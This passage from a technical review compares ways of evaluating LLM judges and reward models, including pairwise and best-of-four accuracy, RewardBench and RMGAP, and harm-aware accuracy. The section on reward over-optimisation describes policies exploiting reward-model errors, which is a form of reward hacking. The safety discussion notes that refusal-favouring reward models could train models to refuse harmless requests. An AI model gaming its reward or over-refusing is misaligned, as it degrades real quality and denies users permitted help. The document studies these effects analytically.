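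The most informative cases are the 3,662 pairs in which the separate scores tied but the reference scores did not. Direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9 per cent of them and was right 78.5 per cent of the time. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which makes the figures for both methods somewhat too high.

With four candidates the evidence is mixed. On 3,741 prompts, choosing the answer with the most wins in direct comparisons raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 per cent, but hardly any of these prompts had verdicts for all six pairs. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons on smaller samples, recovery was lower than with separate scoring, falling from 26.2 to 12.3 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8 to 68.6 per cent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Limiting them to four per prompt, to bring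 token use closer to that of separate scoring, gave 14.5 and 73.2 per cent, still below separate scoring. These samples are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them, but they are a good reason to test direct comparison with the intended number of candidates before adopting it.

### Which model was the judge?

GPT-5's 79.8 per cent in the small test is hard to reconcile with the 21.0 per cent in the main one, since it supposedly scored four answers to each prompt separately in both. An earlier paper, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), may explain the difference. It describes what appear to be the same prompts and sets of Llama answers, but there GPT-5 produced the reference scores and GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, was the judge. The 2026 paper says its reference scores come from an earlier stage of the same project, but it names the same version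 of GPT-5 as the judge.

If the reference scores are the same, they come from a language model, not human votes. GPT-5 would then have been compared with its own earlier scores and matched them surprisingly poorly, unless the scores attributed to it actually came from GPT-4.1-nano. In that case, the improvement from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent would partly reflect replacing a weak judge with a strong one, as well as switching from scoring to comparing. The split into between-prompt and within-prompt agreement holds whichever model was the judge.

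### Five judges and a change of order

Landesberg also scored five named judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Global r | Within-prompt r | Tied pairs | Right when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
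| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 leads on both correlations and on recovery. It falls slightly behind Claude Sonnet 4 only when tied pairs are left out. That comparison is misleading because Claude Sonnet 4 tied on most pairs and GPT-5.2 on only a quarter. With ties counted as half right, GPT-5.2 scores about 70 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 about 61.

The global correlation and recovery both rank Claude Sonnet 4 above GPT-4.1-mini, while the other correlation ranks them the other way round. The differences are probably too small to matter. The two judges differ by four points in recovery. The main test's 95 per cent interval for recovery was about two points either way with 5,000 prompts, so it would be roughly seven points either way with 500.

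A developer choosing among these five judges would therefore pick the same one whether they used global correlation or recovery. Global correlation is much less useful for deciding whether a judge is good enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash's global correlation of 0.47 looks respectable, but the judge achieves less than a quarter of the possible improvement. As a rough guide, Landesberg suggests that best-of-four selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4.

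A developer can raise the global correlation without changing which answers win. Landesberg rescaled each judge's scores using a curve fitted to the reference scores. This raised the global correlation by 23 per cent on average, while recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The curve never falls as the judge's score rises, so it cannot put a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one.

If GPT-5 produced the reference scores, GPT-5.2 may lead partly because a closely related model would probably agree with them. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human experts, and GPT-5.2 did much worse there. Without rubrics or reference answers, its average accuracy was 46 per cent, the second lowest of eight judges. The outputs in that benchmark average more than 9,000 tokens, so the tasks differ as well as the labels.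 Chen and colleagues avoid the pooling problem by computing accuracy, rho and tau separately for each query before averaging them.

### Easy candidates and many candidates

Landesberg had a fifth answer to each prompt, from a Llama model instructed to be unhelpful. Adding it to the other four raised the main judge's global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at comparing the original four.

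Pairs that include the bad answer raise the judge's pairwise accuracy from 67.6 to 88.2 per cent. Five answers make ten pairs, and four of them include the bad answer. Two thirds of the other six are tied, which leaves about two once ties are excluded. The judge is right on 98.2 per cent of the pairs with a bad answer and 67.6 per cent of the rest. If the bad answer almost never ties, overall accuracy is (4 × 98.2 + 2 × 67.6)/6 = 88 per cent, close to the published 88.2.

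Recovery rises too, from 21.0 to 67.2 per cent, because a random choice now picks the bad answer one time in five and the judge almost never does. The within-prompt correlation is also misleading here, because the judge and the reference agree that the bad answer is worse than the others to the same prompt. Developers therefore need to test a judge on candidates like those it will score in use, whichever measure they report.

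In ordinary best-of-N sampling, all the candidates come from one policy and may be very similar. Landesberg tested this on 24 prompts, with four answers each from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The global correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2 per cent. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but the gap is in the same direction as in the main test.

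The number of candidates also matters. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for information and write reports. They took records of the agents' steps and finished reports, and used a language model to insert one specific flaw, such as a false citation, into a copy of each. Human annotators checked the results. A judge was correct only if it scored the original higher than the flawed copy, so ties counted as failures. Even with only two candidates, the best judges were right just 45.7 per cent of the time for flaws in reasoning, 54.5 per cent for tool use and 47.5 per cent for reports.

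Accuracy was lower still in a best-of-N test, where the judge had to score the original above four to seven flawed versions at once. It fell more for records of an agent's steps than for final reports. *Time to REFLECT* suggests that this is because several long records are harder to compare than several reports.

Some fall in accuracy was unavoidable under this rule, because a judge that scores each version separately can be correct on a group only if it is correct on every pair in it. With four flawed versions, a judge that is right on half the pairs and makes independent errors will be right on only one group in 16. If its successes are concentrated in the same groups, accuracy will fall much less. The lower figure therefore shows that accuracy on pairs is a poor estimate of how often a judge will find the one sound candidate in a larger set, but it does not show that judges get worse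 at scoring when there are more candidates.

### When the aim is to rank whole systems

Landesberg argues that global measures can still be appropriate for comparing whole systems, where many errors on individual answers average out. A study by Landesberg and Narayan provides some support for this. GPT-4.1-nano's average raw scores put 90.9 per cent of the pairs of systems in the right order, and rescaling the scores with an adjustment for answer length raised this to 94.4 per cent. However, one of the five systems was deliberately unhelpful, which made four of the ten pairs easier to order.

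However, a high global correlation does not show that a judge's errors will average out. Suppose that in the two-prompt example one system wrote answers A and C and another wrote B and D. The reference scores average 60 for the first system and 50 for the second. Judge X, which has a correlation of 0.95, gives them averages of 50 and 60 and so ranks them in the wrong order, while judge Y ranks them correctly. If all systems answer the same prompts, agreement about which prompts have good answers does not help to rank the systems, just as it does not help to choose an answer. A more direct test is to average the judge's scores for each system and compare the resulting ranking with the reference ranking.

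A small number of systems limits that test too. Han and Kim checked how their judges' rankings of nine systems would change if each judge's disagreements with the human votes were random. Every judge's actual tau fell within the range this would produce, so with only nine systems, tau could not show whether a judge was biased or merely inconsistent. Combining the judges did not solve the problem. A majority vote of all five had a tau of 0.78, below the 0.89 of the best two.

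*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges on 18 systems, using Chatbot Arena's ranking as the reference. On one set of prompts, three judges reached a rho of at least 0.93. The judges that were most accurate on individual pairs were not always the best at ranking systems, even with the same prompts and systems, so a developer cannot safely substitute one test for the other.

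The high correlations also depended on large differences between the systems. When Gao and colleagues counted only pairs of systems with similar human ratings, agreement dropped sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, tau fell by about 0.25 on one set of prompts when the systems were no more than about 40 Arena rating points apart. Developers often compare systems this close, for example when they use a judge to choose between versions of the same model.

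## From pairs to best-of-four in reward-model benchmarks

In best-of-N sampling, a reward model has to find one good response among several, but the first benchmark for reward models tested them on pairs of responses. Newer benchmarks include more wrong answers for each prompt. This lowers every model's score and can change how the models rank, because two models with the same pairwise accuracy can differ greatly in how often they find the best response.

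### One wrong answer, then several

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench*, the first public benchmark for reward models, in March 2024. Each item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and the reason for the choice is subtle but checkable, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the rejected response. The benchmark measures pairwise accuracy.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues used both formats in *RMB* (2025). They took prompts from real users, collected responses from 14 language models and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5. They used these scores to build pairs and lists, with each list containing one winner and two to five losers. A reward model passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser. The labels are noisy. On a sample of pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 about 75 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 78 per cent for harmlessness.

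Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. About 70 per cent of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chats, and all but 102 prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones. The method for labelling answers right or wrong depends on the domain. For precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks each response. For factuality, two language models must agree on the label. For mathematics, the researchers took a majority vote among sampled answers and then checked every item by hand.

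In *RMGAP* (2026), Zhou and Li test whether a reward model adapts to what the user asks for. Each of the 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, and each response has a prompt for which it is the best fit. In one item, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits someone drafting court documents, and a long, chatty explanation suits a workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts per item.

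| Benchmark | Size | Responses per prompt | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | 2 | 50% |
| RMB, pairs | 17,131 pairs | 2 | 50% |
| RMB, lists | 3,786 lists | 3 to 6 | 33% to 17% |
| RewardBench 2, without Ties | 1,763 prompts | 4 | 25% |
| RMGAP | 13,164 prompts | 4 | 25% for best-of-four |

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format alone, because choosing among four responses instead of two lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%.

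### Equal on pairs, unequal on lists

Suppose two models each score the answers to 100 prompts, and each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. Model X ranks all three wrong answers above the right one on 20 prompts. Model Y never does this, but it ranks exactly one wrong answer above the right one on 60 prompts.

| Model | Prompts with no error | Prompts lost to one wrong answer | Prompts lost to all three | Pairs right, of 300 | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
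|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 0 | 20 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Y | 40 | 60 | 0 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Both models make 60 errors, but X's fall on 20 prompts and Y's on 60. Because one error is enough to fail a prompt, X fails 20 prompts and Y fails 60.

If a reward model's pairwise accuracy is a, its best-of-four accuracy can be no higher than a and no lower than 1 − 3(1 − a), or zero if that is negative. Independent errors would give a³. Real reward models usually do better than that because the right answer's score is the same in its comparisons with all three wrong answers, so a score that is too low tends to cause several errors at once. The best reward model on RMGAP has a pairwise accuracy of 0.70 and a best-of-four accuracy of 0.49, whereas independent errors would give 0.34.

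X is clearly the better choice for best-of-four sampling, but the two models are equally accurate for a developer who only needs to label pairs for training data. Unlike Landesberg's recovery measure, best-of-four accuracy still treats a near miss the same as a terrible choice.

### Where the order changes

RMGAP reports both accuracies for 24 reward models and judges. Only four of the 276 pairs of models change order between the two rankings, so tau is 0.97. The models in each of those four pairs are neighbours in the rankings. In the table, "listwise" means that a language model ranks all four responses in one answer, and "EndoRM" means that the score comes from the probability a language model assigns to the response's text.

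| Model | Pairwise accuracy, % (rank) | Best-of-four accuracy, % (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97 (1) | 49.16 (2) |
| Qwen3-235B, listwise | 69.77 (2) | 49.27 (1) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 67.99 (3) | 46.62 (4) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, listwise | 67.83 (4) | 46.75 (3) |
| Qwen3-8B, EndoRM | 59.89 (13) | 36.10 (14) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, listwise | 58.23 (14) | 36.84 (13) |
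| Llama-3.1-8B, listwise | 50.08 (20) | 24.88 (21) |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.01 (21) | 25.15 (20) |

The winner changes, but by a margin of a tenth of a point, and the change depends on Zhou and Li giving their four domains equal weight, although chat has 397 items and the others have between 222 and 253 each. If every item counts equally, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B leads on best-of-four accuracy too, by 50.1 to 49.8 per cent, and third and fourth place no longer swap.

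A developer choosing between the top two would learn more from a third measure, consistency. This is how often a model ranks the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt. The Skywork model does so 58 per cent of the time and Qwen3-235B 16 per cent.

The scoring rule affects the lowest-ranked models on RMGAP differently. When Llama-3.1-8B rates each response separately from 1 to 10, its pairwise accuracy is 30 per cent and its best-of-four accuracy is 9.6 per cent, both far below chance. RMGAP counts a tie as a failure, and a judge with ten possible ratings probably gives tied ratings often. RewardBench 2 instead gives half a point for a two-way tie at the top, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie.

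RMB shows larger changes. For helpfulness, the same three models lead on both measures, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, and rho between the two rankings of 19 models is 0.93. GPT-4o drops from fourth to seventh, but its score is within 0.01 of the fourth-place score. For harmlessness, the two measures also share the same top three, led by GPT-4o, but rho is only 0.65.

Two rows that look like a mistake account for much of that low correlation, and rho rises to 0.91 without them. Each of the two Skywork critic models has the same harmlessness score on pairs as on lists (0.614 for one and 0.578 for the other), although their helpfulness scores differ by more than 0.1 between the formats. Zhou and colleagues take this match as a sign of the critics' potential on lists, but a copying error seems more likely.

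Some of the changes that remain are still large enough to affect a choice:

| Model, on harmlessness | Type | Pairs (rank of 19) | Lists (rank of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | 0.764 (4) | 0.518 (12) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.759 (5) | 0.603 (5) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 0.663 (13) | 0.497 (14) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLM judge | 0.661 (14) | 0.299 (17) |

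ArmoRM and Gemini 1.5 Pro are almost level on pairs but 20 points apart on lists, much like models X and Y. This is probably because a reward model scores the winner once, whereas a judge in RMB compares two responses at a time. The judge has to reach a separate correct verdict against every loser, and its errors are less likely to fall on the same prompts. With three losers and independent errors, Gemini's pairwise accuracy would give 0.29 on lists, close to its actual score. Zhou and colleagues add that judges sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their safety policies, and a single neutral verdict fails a list. In RMGAP, every method scores each response or ranks all four together, which may be why the order of models barely changes there.

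The difference can also be small when both models are judges of the same kind. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports RMB results on safety and code for several 7-billion-parameter judges. RISE-Judge leads CompassJudger-2 on pairs, 82.2 to 81.8 per cent, but trails it on lists, 69.0 to 69.6 per cent.

### How RewardBench 2 computes its score

RewardBench 2 has six domains: factuality (475 prompts), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus (495) and Ties (102). Focus tests whether a model prefers an answer to the user's question over answers to slightly different questions. In every domain but Ties, the score is best-of-four accuracy. Malik and colleagues tried having LLM judges rate each answer separately and choose directly among the four answers, and reported the better result.

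The Ties domain has questions with several valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and about 19 candidate answers per prompt. The score combines two tests. First, every valid answer must score higher than every invalid one. Second, the gap between valid and invalid answers must be larger than the spread among the valid ones. Suppose two reward models score four answers as follows:

| Model | Red | Green | Blue | Brown (invalid) | Lowest valid − invalid | Spread of valid answers |
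|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Both models pass the first test, but only the first model passes the second test. Best-of-N sampling would return red with either model. In RLHF the sizes of the scores matter, and the second model would reward the policy more for switching from blue to red than for switching from brown to blue.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Some researchers change the Ties rule or drop the domain because it does not suit their models. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves it out, and *VERA* (2026) replaces the margins with a simple choice and warns that its results are not comparable with published ones. Without Ties, the winner in Malik and colleagues' published table stays the same, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B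 rises from sixth to third and LMUnit-llama3.1-70b falls from third to fifth.

Training can also lower Ties scores while raising scores in other domains. The four-billion-parameter judge in *BiArbiter* (2026) scores 78.8 on Ties, compared with 87.2 for the model it was trained from. The paper attributes the drop to training that sharpens the margins between responses.

### Predicting best-of-16 results

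To test whether the benchmark predicts performance in use, Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the prompts came from seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The Pearson correlation between the average benchmark score and the average result on these tests was 0.87. Factuality had the highest correlation of any domain, while Focus and Ties had lower ones. Benchmark scores predicted results much less reliably when the reward models were used for PPO training.

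Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference. The 0.87 may therefore not hold for a developer with a strong policy and easy prompts.

A high correlation for a best-of-four benchmark does not show that pairs would have done worse. The paper gives scores on both versions of RewardBench for 17 of its own reward models, along with their best-of-16 results, which allows a direct comparison:

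| Correlation with best-of-16 results | RewardBench (pairs) | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r, all 17 models | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Spearman's rho, all 17 models | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Pearson's r, without the three weakest | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The older benchmark does better in the first row, and RewardBench 2 does better in the other two. The three weakest models come from a group that Malik and colleagues made deliberately bad by training them on reversed preferences. These three have the lowest scores on both benchmarks, and one is so far below the rest, in best-of-16 as well, that it largely determines Pearson's r. The last row leaves them out, which is closer to the choice a developer faces, since nobody choosing by benchmark score would consider them. That row favours RewardBench 2, but it covers only 14 models, and the two benchmarks differ in their prompts as well as their format.

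RMB allows a cleaner comparison because its pairs and lists come from the same prompts and responses. Zhou and colleagues used reward models to pick among five answers and compared the results with the models' ranks on the benchmark. The list scores generally predicted the results better than the pair scores did.

### What the average hides about safety

A developer who wants a reward model for safety training might take one near the top of the RewardBench 2 table. These are four of the 21 models in the 2025 version:

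| Overall rank | Model | Average | Safety | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| 9 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 96.4 | 69.9 | 41.9 |
| 15 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3 | 96.9 | 67.2 | 37.5 |

The model in 15th place has the highest safety score in the table, with about 14 wrong choices on 450 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in fifth place, has the lowest, with about 54. Gemini ranks higher overall because it leads by more than 22 points in both mathematics and precise instruction following, and these leads outweigh its deficits in the other four domains.

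The overall winner would be a good choice here, since its safety score is 0.2 points below the best, a difference of one prompt out of 450. The average misleads mainly when the developer cannot use the winner, for example because of its licence or size, and chooses a lower-ranked model instead. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the benchmark, told VentureBeat that users should choose by the "dimensions that matter most to them".

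Malik and colleagues note that providers' content filters may have blocked some requests, which could have lowered the safety scores of models such as Gemini. Each safety item has one response that at least partly declines the request and three that comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals would do very well on these items, although it could train a policy to refuse harmless requests. The original RewardBench is a useful second check because it includes both prompts that a model should answer and prompts it should refuse.

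An average can also hide a drop in safety accuracy during development. *VERA* describes a method for training judges on general preference data. An eight-billion-parameter judge improved in five domains over the earlier stage of training, but its accuracy in the sixth, safety, fell from 81.4 to 50.4 per cent. In a six-domain average, gains of just over six points in each of the other five would cancel out that loss.

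### The leaderboard since its launch

Skywork released its V2 reward models in July 2025, a month after RewardBench 2 came out, and they took first and sixth place in the later version of the table. PGRM, a Databricks model in fourth place, was the latest addition to Ai2's *reward-bench* repository in September 2025. The introduction to the RewardBench 2 paper still describes leading models as scoring below 40 per cent on precise instructions and below 70 per cent on mathematics, but the best scores in its table are now 66.3 and 89.8. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Starling-RM-34B, which led the original RewardBench at its launch, scores only 45.5 on RewardBench 2. A Stanford University database lists results for 188 models and does not yet class the benchmark as saturated.

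The leader's score is in some doubt. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench, by finding items on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to choose the official answer. On the preference items they flagged, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B chose the official answer 78 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for its peers.

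A model that has learned what good answers look like should not agree so often with wrong labels. Land and Bikel suggest two explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their data. The first is that the training data may have included benchmark items, since Skywork selected its 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million, according to *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. The second is that the developers may have tuned the data and the choice of model to benchmarks like this one. Either would raise both pairwise and best-of-four accuracy, so changing the scoring rule would not reveal the problem. A developer can test for it by having the model choose among responses to new, unpublished prompts.

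## Which measure of reward-model error predicts the trained model

In best-of-N sampling, a reward model only has to score responses the policy already writes. Training changes the policy, so the reward model also has to score responses the original policy would rarely have written. If it overrates some of them, the policy learns to write more like them. The reward scores then keep rising while the true quality of the responses levels off or falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. A measure of error that predicts how well a reward model chooses among responses may therefore fail to predict the result of training.

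### Flipped labels and policy regret

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each to create known amounts of error. They then used each model in turn as the "gold" standard, whose scores counted as the truth, and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs.

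Policy regret is the quality lost by training on a proxy instead of the gold model. Wen and colleagues measured it through the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved:

share of gain = (proxy-trained policy − starting policy) / (gold-trained policy − starting policy)

where the gold model scores all three policies. If the starting policy scores 2, the gold-trained policy 6 and the proxy-trained policy 5, the share is 3/4.

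Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs correlated with this share, with a rho of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. With PPO, the policy trained on the most accurate proxy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, where always coming first would give 1 and always coming second would give 0.5.

They then collected five responses per prompt and compared ten measures of error. The table shows rho between some of these measures and the share of gain.

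| Measure of error | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Tau, five responses | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Rho, five responses | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| NDCG, five responses | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Calibration error, five responses | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The choice of measure made almost no difference, except for calibration error, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its success rate. This may be because the proxies Wen and colleagues made differ mainly in how many labels were flipped, which any reasonable measure will detect.

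The choice of responses mattered more. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the result best when each test pair contained a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, it predicted best when each pair contained a top response and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses. Accuracy also predicted the PPO results less well as the researchers rewrote more of the test prompts.

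### Human votes on trained policies

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which measures on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, predict training results. The benchmark includes 16,038 human preferences between responses from 20 language models. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different existing reward model, and then compared the copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

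The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. The original policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top choice became the preferred response, and a response from a randomly chosen place in its ranking became the rejected one.

Accuracy on the human preferences was the best predictor of the policies' Arena scores, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Tau and rho had correlations near zero, and RewardBench scores had a negative one. Tau and pairwise accuracy are equivalent when computed on the same items, but they could differ here because accuracy was computed on pairs of responses, while tau and rho were computed on the ranking of the 20 language models that each reward model's preferences implied.

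The published results for hard prompts show how far apart the levels can be. The untrained policy had an Arena score of 1178.

| Reward model | Accuracy on responses, % | Tau on 20 language models | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.82 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 0.78 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 0.57 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 0.52 | 1200 |
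| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 0.77 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.72 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.84 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 0.56 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3 | 0.68 | 1172 |

A developer choosing by tau would pick Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, which has the lowest accuracy of the nine and left the policy no better than before. Accuracy would instead favour Athene-RM-70B, which produced the best policy. In its summary *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, suggests using accuracy to choose a model for training and rho to choose a judge for comparing systems.

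On these hard prompts, the Pearson correlation with the Arena scores is 0.71 for accuracy and 0.06 for tau. Much of the 0.71 comes from the two Athene models, which share a developer. Without them, the correlations fall to 0.28 for accuracy and −0.52 for tau. The headline correlation of 0.77 is the best of many combinations of measure and prompt category, so it is probably somewhat too high.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the trained model's performance better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one domain during training. But they trained with DPO, and the reward model never scored anything the policy wrote as it changed, so the experiment could not show how much a policy would exploit such weaknesses in PPO.

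### The reward model's lineage

In 2025, Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and tested the resulting policies on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on comparable preference data reached 60.3. Very poor scores on RewardBench 2 predicted poor policies, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, close to 60.3, as long as they were well matched to the policy.

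Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model but had different later training. Reward models built on the Llama version scored well on the benchmark but often failed to improve the Tulu policy. A reward model trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse. Changing the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not remove the gap, and other benchmarks did not reveal it either. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the high-scoring model.

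The flat results among well-matched models may partly reflect how the researchers scored the policies. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from several training runs, so if a policy improved and then got worse, only the improvement would appear.

### Errors that do no harm

All of these accuracy measures treat a wrong ranking as bad for training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some are harmless and some speed up learning. Their theory covers policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In its simplest case, a single step of training changes each response's score within the policy (its logit, which determines its probability) in proportion to

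push = probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Training makes responses that score below the average less likely. If a reward model ranks two such responses in the wrong order, both still become less likely. An error about a very unlikely response also has little effect, because the update is multiplied by that response's probability.

The same formula explains how an error can help. One of the paper's simulations has five possible responses, with the rewards and starting probabilities shown below. The pushes follow from the formula.

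| Response | True reward | Starting probability | Push with true rewards | Push if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad ones | −1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, training reinforces the mediocre response eight times as strongly as the best one because the policy generates it ten times as often. The policy comes to produce mostly the mediocre response and takes a long time to switch to the best one. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response as low as the bad ones, only the best response becomes more likely. Yet this error lowers pairwise accuracy from 7 out of 7 to 4 out of 7, with ties counted as failures. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by the mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the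 start.

They saw a similar effect when they trained small language models to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier, giving half marks for each could leave the policy satisfying only the easy one. Giving marks only for full success could teach both, but in the main example it worked in about half the runs and taught neither constraint in the rest.

### Harm-aware accuracy

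Shang and colleagues turned the theory into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. Like ordinary accuracy, it counts a prompt as correct if the preferred response scores highest, but it also does so if all the other responses score below the policy's average:

highest score of a rejected response < max(score of preferred response, policy's average score)

Suppose the policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and the reward model's scores for them average 5. If the reward model gives that prompt's preferred response a 3 and its rejected response a 4, ordinary accuracy counts an error but harm-aware accuracy does not. If the scores are 6 and 7, both measures count an error.

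Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training four small policies with 13 reward models each, repeating every run three times. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true scores. The table, calculated from the published results, shows the rho between each measure and the policy's improvement. It also shows regret, the percentage of the best available improvement that a developer would lose by choosing the top reward model on each measure.

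| Policy | Rho, accuracy | Rho, harm-aware | Regret, accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The new measure improves the correlation for both Llama policies, but even 0.4 is weak. With 13 models, rho must reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. For Qwen, the two measures rank the reward models identically. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has not been trained to follow instructions, so its own responses probably score so low that the test responses don't fall below their average.

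The falls in regret depend on very few prompts. For the larger Llama policy, harm-aware accuracy changes the top choice, and the new choice leads the old one by 0.930 to 0.926, or two prompts out of 500. For OLMo, the same change depends on one prompt and makes the choice worse.

A GPT model compared the larger Llama policy before and after training with each of 13 reward models. The most accurate reward model produced the policy with the lowest win rate, 64.6 per cent, and the least accurate produced the one with the highest, 76.9 per cent.

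The choice of prompts again mattered more than the scoring rule. The figures above come from prompts used in training. When Shang and colleagues computed accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead, the same reward model scored best on both measures for all four policies. A developer who chose it would have given up 28, 24, 25 and 6 per cent of the best improvement, in the order of the table.

These results also cast some doubt on matching lineage as a general rule. A reward model built on Llama produced the best Qwen policy, ahead of four built on Qwen. One built on Google's Gemma came second for the larger Llama policy. The experiments differ in several ways from those of Malik and colleagues, who measured success by performance on tasks rather than with another reward model, so lineage may still matter in their setting.

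### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward model mainly needs to rank the best responses correctly. They study where training ends up, assuming that it reaches the best trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the starting policy. The trained policy is then

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

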